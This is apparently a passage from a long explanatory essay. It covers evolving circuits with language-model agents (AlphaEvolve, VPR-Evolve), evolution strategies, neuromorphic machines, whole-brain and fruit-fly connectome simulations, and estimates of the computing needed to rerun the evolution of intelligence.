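Vasicek recommended replacing blind mutations with changes based on knowledge of circuits, which language models can now supply. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a computer program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for more changes.

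One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the code that describes an arithmetic circuit in Google's own AI chips. Engineers had already optimised this circuit heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Conventional design software found the same saving at a later stage, so the result was real but modest.

In *VPR-Evolve*, Wu, Jafri and colleagues (2026) evolved the design software itself. Putting a circuit on an FPGA requires a program that decides which cell holds each part and which wires connect the parts. Engineers usually adjust the program's settings to suit a difficult circuit, but Wu and colleagues had language-model agents rewrite the code of one widely used open-source program, VPR. One agent proposed a change, another implemented it and ran the new program on the target circuit, and a third kept the change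 only if the score improved. When the search stalled, it restarted from the best rejected change.

On the largest of five test circuits, the agents tried 25 code changes, while a conventional tuning program tried 2,645 combinations of settings and ended with a worse score. One successful change replaced only six lines. It altered how the code weighed distance when grouping parts and cut the delay along the circuit's slowest path from 47.91 to 46.65 nanoseconds.

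The headline improvement of up to 2.7% is in a combined score that starts at 1,000 and falls by one for every percentage point of weighted improvement in delay, wire length and running time. The 2.7% drop, to 973, therefore means a weighted improvement of about 27%. Most of that came from shorter running time on a circuit that the original program usually failed to finish within 3,000 seconds. That circuit's delay fell by less than 4%. On another circuit, delay fell by 9.8% and wire length by 18.1%.

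In 17 of 19 trials, a program that the agents had adapted to one circuit also beat the original program on a different circuit. A better rule for grouping parts can help with circuits in general, unlike Thompson's circuit, which suited one patch of silicon.

These searches need far fewer candidates than Thompson's because the language model was trained on an enormous amount of human engineering. De Garis wanted to use evolution because it could find designs beyond human understanding, and a search that depends on human knowledge only partly meets that aim.

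### Evolution with millions of parameters

Petersen and colleagues' view that evolution is infeasible for large models has also dated somewhat. Evolution strategies are a family of methods that turn scores into an approximate slope. The computer makes n copies of a network and adds a different set of small random changes, ε, to the parameters of each. It scores every copy and then moves the original network towards the changes that scored well:

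new parameters = old parameters + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here F is a copy's score, usually measured against the average, σ is the size of the random changes and α sets how far the network moves. The network moves towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The method needs no backward pass, and the copies can run on separate machines that exchange little more than their scores.

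Salimans and colleagues, in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), used 1,440 processor cores to train a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. De Garis's group had failed at this kind of task because it took too long. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues scaled the method much further in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusting language models with billions of parameters using only 30 copies per round. They beat the standard reinforcement-learning methods on a number puzzle.

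Thirty scores provide little information about billions of separate parameters. The method probably worked because gradient training had already brought the models to a point where many small changes in roughly the right direction would improve them. Reinforcement learning was also a weaker competitor than it sounds. It has a score for the finished answer but no formula connecting that score to each word, so it too has to estimate its slopes from noisy trials. Evolution strategies face stronger competition on tasks such as recognising digits, where an exact slope is available.

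### Choosing a method

Gradient training is the obvious choice for a task with plenty of examples and some tolerance for errors, and it may be best to train a conventional network first and convert it to logic afterwards. An exact circuit, such as a multiplier, is best designed with conventional software. Evolution can then remove gates, with a formal check on every change. Evolution is also a good way to start with an unfamiliar material or a chip with physical quirks, but gradient training is likely to be faster once there are enough measurements to train a model of the device. Language models are most useful when working code already exists to improve and there is a reliable automatic test.

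De Garis's project belongs mostly in the first group. His modules had to match target signals, and he wrote the rules of their simulated neurons himself, so he could have made those rules smooth and used gradient training. He preferred evolution because it doesn't require anyone to understand the solution, but neither does gradient training, which can produce networks just as intricate and hard to explain. A brain's complexity is therefore a reason not to design one by hand, but it doesn't favor evolution over gradient training.

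## How close does built hardware come to a brain?

Engineers have designed, rather than evolved, electronic "brains" far larger than the one de Garis planned. Special-purpose machines can now hold billions of artificial neurons, and in 2026 a Chinese supercomputer simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. Nobody has shown that any of these systems can behave like an animal with a similar number of neurons. The most convincing behaviour so far comes from a much smaller simulation of a fruit fly, which uses wiring copied from a real fly to find the source of a smell.

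### Four meanings of "brain-like"

A machine can resemble a brain in its parts and wiring, in the signals its parts exchange, in how it learns, or in what it does. A machine that resembles a brain in one of these ways may not resemble it in the others. For example, a chip can send spikes along wiring that no animal has, and some trained logic networks recognise photographs without using spikes.

A neuron count covers only the number of parts, not how they connect. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) lists two simulations that each ran on a single FPGA. One had up to 2.6 billion neurons. Ye's own had 166,700 but was arguably harder to build. The larger network used a regular pattern of connections, which takes little storage. Ye used the measured wiring of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which is irregular, so the board had to store all 25.6 million connections.

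A neuron count is no more informative when the neurons are alive. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a prototype in Singapore with 16 million human neurons, grown from stem cells on twenty electrode-covered chips. That is about as many neurons as a frog has, but they aren't wired like a frog's, and no published benchmark shows how much useful work the rack can do.

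### What one neuron does

Comparing counts also assumes that one artificial neuron is worth one real one. The CAM-Brain Machine's neuron was just a four-bit counter of incoming spikes. Most large simulations use a slightly more realistic unit, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In Ye's version, an arriving spike adds to an input current, and the current pushes up the neuron's voltage. Leaving out any constant background input, the rule for each step of a tenth of a millisecond is roughly:

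new voltage = 0.995 × old voltage + 0.005 × old current

new current = 0.98 × old current + the strengths of any arriving spikes

Because both quantities leak away, spikes that arrive together have more effect than the same spikes spread over a second. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets to zero, and it doesn't respond to inputs for 2.2 milliseconds.

The counter and the leaky unit are both point neurons, which add up their inputs as if every synapse were in the same place. A pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, spreads thousands of synapses over a branching tree of dendrites. Several inputs close together on one branch can set off a local electrical surge, so a synapse's effect depends on its location and on recent activity at neighbouring synapses.

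Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this adds. They fed varied inputs to a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell, then trained artificial neural networks to predict when the cell would fire. An accurate imitation took a network with seven layers. In an earlier version of the paper, they had found that a single hidden unit was enough to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron. The journal version (2021) traced much of the difference to NMDA receptors on the dendrites. Without them, a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the researchers' own institute in Jerusalem, puts the size of the full imitation at about 600 to 900 point neurons.

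Multiplying the whole brain's neuron count by 900 would be a mistake, because about four-fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few short dendrites. The networks also imitated a model of a cell, not a living one, and a different kind of network might need fewer units. The ELSC article acknowledges that no one knows how much of this complexity the brain uses. By analogy, reproducing every voltage inside a pocket calculator would take far more computing than doing its sums. Still, a machine with a billion point neurons may have much less computing power than a billion cortical cells.

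### The largest neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips imitate some properties of neurons, usually their spikes. They can save energy because much of the hardware is idle until a spike arrives.

In 2024 Intel delivered a machine called Hala Point, about the size of a microwave oven, to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. According to Intel, it can hold 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Its neuron capacity is roughly that of an owl's brain, but Intel's announcement, reprinted in Magazine Industry USA as *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*, says the machine is not intended for modelling brains. Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* describes it as a tool for testing brain-based computing on a large scale, including for the agency that maintains American nuclear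 weapons.

These capacities are best cases. Hala Point's rating works out to about a million neurons for each of its 1,152 chips. Ye reports that when other researchers loaded a fly's brain onto chips of the same type, its 140,000 neurons needed twelve of them. The simulation ran anywhere from 18 times faster than a living fly's brain to almost six times slower, depending on how active the network was.

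Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University unveiled in 2025, has 960 chips with room for more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. It typically uses about 2,000 watts, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil 'Brain-Like' Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). Its developers have run a version of the DeepSeek language model on it for tasks such as reasoning and mathematics, and have made preliminary simulations of animal brains up to a macaque's. Running the language model shows that the hardware can do useful work, but that model's wiring was not copied from a monkey's brain.

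Recent estimates give the human brain 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, somewhat fewer than de Garis's round numbers. If their power per synapse stayed the same, Hala Point and Darwin Monkey would each need about two megawatts to reach that size, 100,000 times the brain's 20 watts.

The machine with the largest neuron capacity is at the Dresden University of Technology and is built from SpiNNaker2 chips. It will simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time, according to the abstract of a conference talk, *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (NEST Conference, 2025). Steve Furber, who designed the first SpiNNaker machine, says in the university's announcement that this is more than five times the capacity of his original (TU Dresden, 2025). Each chip contains 152 small general-purpose processors, so the neurons are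 simulated largely in software. This may be why Zhejiang University can also claim a record, for the first machine to put more than two billion neurons on dedicated neuromorphic chips. Smaller SpiNNaker2 systems are already in use elsewhere, including one at Sandia for 150 to 180 million neurons. The manufacturer says it will serve research that includes nuclear deterrence (SpiNNcloud, 2025).

BrainScaleS-2, a European system, signals more like real neurons do, but it has far fewer neurons. Each is an analogue circuit whose voltage rises and falls continuously, somewhat like a cell's. The system will have 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses once all 24 of its chips are installed, according to EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2*.

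Engineers designed the circuits in all these machines without using evolutionary search. The machines are evidence that people can manufacture very large numbers of simple artificial neurons, which de Garis also expected, but they provide no support for evolving them.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a person

Ordinary supercomputers have gone further. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. Their main results are about computing performance. The program sustained 24 quadrillion calculations a second and lost only 9% of its efficiency as the network and node count grew together.

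The wiring of this "brain" came from magnetic resonance scans. These show roughly how brain regions connect but are far too coarse to resolve a single synapse, so a program had to generate the individual connections. To save memory, Feng and colleagues had the computer regenerate connections as needed, using a procedure that gives the same result every time. Nobody could store a real person's wiring this way, because it partly reflects what that person has learned and no known formula would reproduce it.

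An earlier model called the Digital Brain also had 86 billion neurons, with 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors. Its developers fitted it to a person's brain scans and reported that it closely reproduced the blood-flow signals of a brain at rest. Each point in such a scan averages the activity of many neurons, so very different networks could produce the same signal. Another group simulated a human-sized cerebellum of 68 billion neurons, but each second of activity took 578 seconds, or almost ten minutes, to simulate.

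In 2025 American and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. They simulated fewer neurons than CerebroSim but in more detail, modelling each as a tree of many electrical compartments instead of a point. The simulation used 145,728 nodes, with about 62 neurons on each. CerebroSim fitted 4.7 million neurons on each node, though its nodes were much more powerful. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

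The simulated cortex was at rest, as the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* notes, and had no body to control. In a news release quoted by GeekWire, Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, called the simulation "a technical milestone" that gave his team confidence in building larger models. That description is fair, because the run showed that a computer can handle this many detailed neurons but left open whether they would do what a mouse's cortex does.

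### A fly's wiring in a virtual body

To test whether copied wiring produces the right behaviour, researchers need a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses between them. They make one by cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope and tracing every fibre from slice to slice. The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal with a finished connectome.

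In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of the fly's brain into a working model using very simple rules. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain, with a positive sign if the connection excites and a negative sign if it inhibits. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that control feeding. The model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

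Giving such a model a body proved more contentious. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Critics wanted more evidence than a video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks, for example, how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

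*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems' own account, describes how the brain controlled the virtual body. A few of the brain's output neurons triggered turning, speeding up, grooming or feeding, and separate software, trained to imitate real flies, computed the leg movements. People had set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. The visual system's activity was "decorative" and hardly influenced what the fly did.

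About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues showed that a walking virtual fly proves little. They connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, which has only about 300 neurons, to a similar virtual fly body. They trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, another researcher, Benjamin Cowley, said experimenters should check whether a randomly connected brain could do the same. Shiu largely accepted the criticism of his company's fly, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

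Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the check that Cowley wanted. Their map included 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses across the brain and nerve cord. They kept the settings of Shiu's model and did not train it. Smells and approaching objects activated the model's sensory neurons, and the firing of its leg neurons moved a virtual body through nine arenas that contained walls and a total of 32 odour sources. For comparison, they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners.

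| Condition | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring | 18% |
| Measured wiring with the mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain that handles smells and learning. The researchers could turn the fly's attraction to a smell into avoidance by weakening the mushroom body's output synapses, as dopamine does in a real fly, while the fly explored.

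This is much better evidence than the walking videos, because the shuffled network had the same body and the same number of parts, so the measured pattern of connections made the difference. But the researchers wrote the rule that turned leg-neuron activity into steps, and another that let particular neurons in the mushroom body and elsewhere steer. The fly's wiring therefore set the model's direction, while human-written rules coordinated its six legs.

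Minnick and colleagues tested the model on 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven behaved as they should by criteria set in advance. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate the leg muscle's neuron. In a real fly, the two are also connected by a gap junction, a direct electrical contact that the map doesn't include. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through. A smell activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, mostly because one class of neurons was exciting the others too strongly. Cutting that class's output to 15% of its original strength brought the figure into a realistic range, but the map doesn't contain the information needed to set that value.

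Fly wiring can also do tasks unrelated to flies. Ye's single FPGA, which simulated 100 milliseconds of the fly's nervous system in about 87 milliseconds, classified handwritten digits with 86.9% accuracy, using a simple classifier that Ye trained on the activity of 554 neurons. This is impressive engineering on a cheap board, considering that the CAM-Brain Machine used 72 FPGAs to run 1,152 neurons at a time, but it doesn't test whether the copy works like a fly. In September 2026, hobbyists went further and posted videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't go all the way from sensing to acting. The brain in one rhythm game had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

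### How much detail does a copy need?

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain. The coarsest treats whole regions as units. Finer levels add spiking neurons, then the electrical behaviour of each neuron's compartments, then the neuron's chemistry, and eventually single molecules and quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation is feasible if the brain has "scale separation", meaning that at some level a model can replace everything smaller with simple averages or rules and still behave like the original. Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that this level lies between spiking neurons and the cell's chemistry.

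Recent experiments only hint at how much detail a copy needs. To fit the fly brain onto his chip, Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24. Only 42% of the spikes then matched the uncompressed version exactly, but overall activity hardly changed and all 10,000 digit classifications stayed the same. That task didn't require exact spikes, but the missing gap junction mattered a great deal for the escape jump. The necessary detail may therefore depend on the behaviour being reproduced, and a copy that is good enough for following smells could still fail at other behaviours.

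The roadmap's successor is the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, including Shiu and Arkhipov. The report uses "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that produces them through the same internal causes. In its example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none.

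According to the State of Brain Emulation Report website, a minimal emulation must include nearly all the brain's neurons and an accurate map of their synapses, represent different types of cell, use at least point neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. The human-sized simulations fail because they have no accurate synapse map. Minnick's fly model comes much closer, though it gives every neuron the same electrical properties and so hardly distinguishes between cell types. Meeting the minimum doesn't make an emulation accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues judge accuracy separately, by comparing the model's predictions with a living brain.

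Measuring a living brain is harder than mapping a dead one. When the report appeared, no one had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling each neuron apart. The best recordings covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, and they were too slow to catch every spike. For mammals, even mapping had barely begun. The largest finished map of mouse brain covered a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. A similar piece of human cortex had some 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked 104 of them.

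The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues expect better imaging and automatic tracing to reduce the cost further. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as likely a few decades away. The Blue Brain Project gives some reason for caution about such dates. It set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain, and several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to a guide on the State of Brain Emulation Report site.

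### Does structure give function?

Some neuroscientists expect a good enough copy of the brain's structure to reproduce its function. Mineault quotes one of them, Sebastian Seung, whose slogan is "I am my connectome". The best support comes from flies, which have a ring of neurons that works as a compass. The connections around the ring explain how its activity shifts when the fly turns. Minnick's shuffled network is further evidence that the particular wiring matters.

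Worms are the main problem for the view that wiring is enough. Biologists published a map of the nematode's 302 neurons in 1986 and have since completed about ten more, yet a recent embodied model covers only 136 of the neurons, as Minnick and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026). They also cite measurements in living worms, where signals spread differently from what the anatomy predicts. A map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or fast they are, and it omits the hormones and other chemicals that change how a whole circuit responds. Defenders can reasonably reply that better maps will record more of the chemistry, but their claim then becomes that wiring plus an unknown amount of other information is enough, which is much harder to test.

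Success with flies may also not carry over to people. Mineault notes that one fly's brain is wired much like another's, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does is learned. A human emulation would have to capture the changes that a lifetime of experience made to individual synapses, which a map averaged across people would miss.

Other researchers think function doesn't require the brain's structure. Brunton's fly walked with a worm's nervous system, and the best trained logic networks recognise photographs using lookup tables. But matching behaviour in familiar situations doesn't guarantee a match in new ones, which is the weakness of the diary model. This is a serious problem for preserving a particular person or testing a psychiatric drug on a simulated patient. It matters less for solving hard problems, because a machine can do that usefully without making the same mistakes as a brain.

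De Garis wanted a machine of the second sort, so he needed working behaviour rather than an accurate copy of anyone's brain. His evolved modules produced little such behaviour.

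## Could an evolutionary search find a mind?

Natural evolution has already produced minds, so a search of the same kind can succeed. However, the best-known estimate is that simulating the activity of every animal brain in our evolutionary past would take about 10^41 operations, which is far out of reach. A well-designed search could skip much of that work, but nobody knows how much. Evolution on Earth may also have produced minds only through extraordinary luck, in which case even a faithful rerun would probably fail.

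### The argument from natural evolution

De Garis inferred from biology that building intelligent machines is possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already gone further in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), writing that the existence of several intelligent species "should give us great confidence" that engineers could match them about as quickly as they had developed other technologies. He compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Within a few decades of the first successes, aircraft far surpassed these animals.

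Moravec also proposed a general rule: if evolution made something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He thought the computers of the 1970s mainly lacked power and needed about a million times more. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that existing ideas might not be enough even with a billion times more power.

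The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence. He adds that if evolution could do it, people can too, probably within centuries, because unlike evolution they have foresight. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed a history too complex to copy, or an enormous amount of luck, but thinks the argument still makes a good initial case.

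Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that two arguments are mixed together here. One, the argument from problem difficulty, is that if a blind process found intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it somehow. This depends on how good engineers are, which we can't learn from evolution. Someone optimistic enough about engineers can reach the same conclusion without the evolutionary premise.

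The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that a fast enough computer could repeat evolution's work with a genetic algorithm. This is the version that would support de Garis's method, and it needs an estimate of how much computing that would take. Both versions also assume that evolution's success was not a fluke.

### Was Earth lucky?

Suppose that in one universe most planets with life eventually produce intelligence, while in another only one in 10^1000 does. In both universes, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Moravec's rule doesn't account for this observation selection effect. We would be here even if intelligence were almost impossible to evolve.

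Whether our existence is evidence about the odds depends on how you should reason about your own place among all observers, which is an unsettled question in probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and don't yet know your room number.

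Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the people who exist. Heads and tails are equally likely until you see your number. If your number is 10 or lower, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone has such a number after heads but only one person in a hundred does after tails.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. Tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads before you see your number. Seeing a low number exactly cancels this advantage, leaving the two equally likely.

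Under SSA, if you count yourself among all evolved intelligent beings, your existence doesn't help you tell the two universes apart, but under SIA, you should favour the universe where intelligence is common by a factor of about 10^1000. Even biological evidence that favoured the other universe by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter.

The evolutionary argument therefore holds under SIA, with almost no need for evidence from biology. But SIA also has the strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that it is real. People who can't accept that consequence need evidence from the history of life to support the evolutionary argument.

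### What octopuses and crows can add

The selection effect guarantees only that each step necessary for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors. Nothing similar had to happen in other animals, so cleverness that evolved separately in them is evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely simple nervous system. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After a long time probing the bowl and retreating to its den, it comes out and pulls the cork out of the bowl. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to science reporting reproduced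 in DeLong's newsletter, birds and mammals evolved their brain regions for complex cognition independently.

These cases make it unlikely that evolving tool use and flexible learning from a simple nervous system takes extraordinary luck, but they don't show the same for human intelligence. In slides on the subject, Shulman gives three possible explanations: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the last stretch from a crow or chimpanzee to a human may be the hard part, or the shared ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

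A trait that evolved many times may still depend on a lucky step in a common ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many animals, but all of them use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. We also learn little from the lack of a second species as clever as ours, because the first such species may take over the niche, and humans have driven many other species to extinction.

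The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our arrival suggests intelligence is rare. Earth has taken over four billion years to produce us and may have only about another billion before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should probably have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the life of a star. That leaves the possibility that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve, and that Earth was lucky.

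Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines a "hard step" as one that is unlikely to happen in the time available. On planets that complete n such steps, the chance of having finished by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, which is consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished that early. With 100, only about one in five billion would have.

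Hard steps also tend to be spread across the available time, so it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. This is encouraging for engineers who can already match simpler brains. But the method limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, because if we see only the planets where evolution finished in time, a step that would normally take a trillion years looks just like one that would take ten billion.

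The case for hard steps has critics too. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions the assumption that life evolves independently of changes in its star, and argues that conditions on Earth may have delayed human evolution. If so, we could have evolved late without being lucky. Overall, the biological evidence gives the evolutionary argument moderate support, but it can't rule out a rare stroke of luck early on.

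### The computing cost of a rerun

Suppose evolution was not especially lucky. The most quoted estimate of what it would take to repeat it comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a study of how much computing it would take to train an AI with an impact as great as the Industrial Revolution's. She multiplied three rough numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second per animal = 10^41 operations

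The first is the time since nervous systems appeared, rounded down. The other two are based on the assumption that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm. Nematodes are so numerous that their brains together do about as much computing as all human brains do now. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's work, gives the figure as 10^45, but her own calculation comes to 10^41.

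A machine that performs 10^21 operations a second would run about 40,000 times as fast as CerebroSim, the human-sized brain simulation, did in Shenzhen. It would need 10^20 seconds, or about three trillion years, to perform Cotra's total number of operations, which is more than 200 times the age of the universe. To finish in ten years, the search would have to need about 300 billion times fewer operations.

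Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this activity in one year would require a computer capable of 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be.

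That range is a speed, so it can't be compared directly with Cotra's total. Over a year, it amounts to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The lower end also looks too low. Their least demanding neuron model takes about one operation per second, which gives a total speed of 10^34 operations per second, a thousand times their stated minimum. With that correction, the bottom of their range is close to Cotra's estimate.

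### What could make the search cheaper

Much of natural evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom's example is the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. Even when intelligence helped an animal, a bigger brain used more energy and took longer to mature, so selection often favoured other traits. An engineer can score candidates on problem-solving alone, and the candidates don't need to evolve digestive systems because the computer runs on electricity.

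Cotra adds that natural selection is noisy, since a clever animal can still die in a flood. Populations were also probably much larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed. If a search worked as well with 10^15 animals at a time as with 10^21, it would need only a millionth of the computation.

Shorter lives would also help. Testing a candidate for an hour instead of a year cuts the computation almost 9,000-fold, but an hour may be too short to show what the experimenter wants to know. An ability such as mastering a new skill over several months could take months to test, and some of Cotra's scenarios assume tests that cover between one and 32 years of experience.

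A search could also look for a good learner, which would then acquire its other abilities by learning. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years, 10^17 times fewer than her total for evolution. But an infant starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, so this figure leaves out the computation needed to find the learner. She gave only a 5% probability that training on roughly this scale would be enough. A developmental encoding as compact as the human genome (about 750 megabytes) might narrow the search for a learner, though Cotra doubted that researchers would soon find such an encoding.

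The largest savings may come from starting with designs that people already understand. Vasicek's experiments showed that improving a working circuit is much easier than finding one from scratch, and gradient training can replace most of the blind trials. Cotra gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 operations, fewer than she estimates all the animal brains on Earth perform in one second. Such shortcuts make machine intelligence more likely, but the result would owe less to evolution because people would have supplied more of the answer.

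Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), for all anyone knew. On the machine that would take three trillion years, a saving of 5 orders would cut the time to 32 million years, 10 would cut it to about 320 years, and 25 would cut it to a hundred-thousandth of a second. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough, but the range is so wide that their doubt is closer to a hunch than a calculation.

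### What could make it more expensive

Cotra's total covers only brains, but evolving them would also require simulating an environment for them to respond to. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this with the program AlphaGo, which couldn't have learned Go without a simulated board. He is unsure how detailed the environment would have to be for intelligence to evolve. The video game Minecraft needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10^11 operations a second, while simulating a physically realistic Earth could be beyond any supercomputer.

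Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated that running one Minecraft-sized world for the whole of evolution would add 5 × 10^27 operations, which is negligible beside Cotra's estimate of 10^41. However, one such world could hardly hold 10^21 animals. If each animal had its own world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 operations, or 50 million times Cotra's estimate. The true number of operations would depend on how many animals could share a world and how simple that world could be.

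Simulating bodies would take more computation, since a simulated animal needs senses and some way to act. Cotra's count already includes the brains of rivals and predators, but it leaves out their bodies and the plants and microbes that shaped animal evolution. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that a true upper limit would have to include the molecules. Ahuja and Schmidt put that calculation at 10^60 operations, and say that even this is probably too low because it allows just one operation per atom per second.

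Shulman and Bostrom consider such realism unnecessary. They think an artificial world built to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. That seems right for many skills. AlphaGo, for example, mastered Go in a world that contained only the game. But nobody has evolved general intelligence in a simple world, so we still don't know how much of nature's complexity a search can leave out.

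Ege Erdil, whose estimate Ahuja and Schmidt describe, calculated that the energy Earth receives from the Sun could power 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt assumed that living things compute about as efficiently as a human brain or body, which lowered the figure to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but a rerun of evolution could require more computing, because simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself, as in a weather simulation that followed every raindrop.

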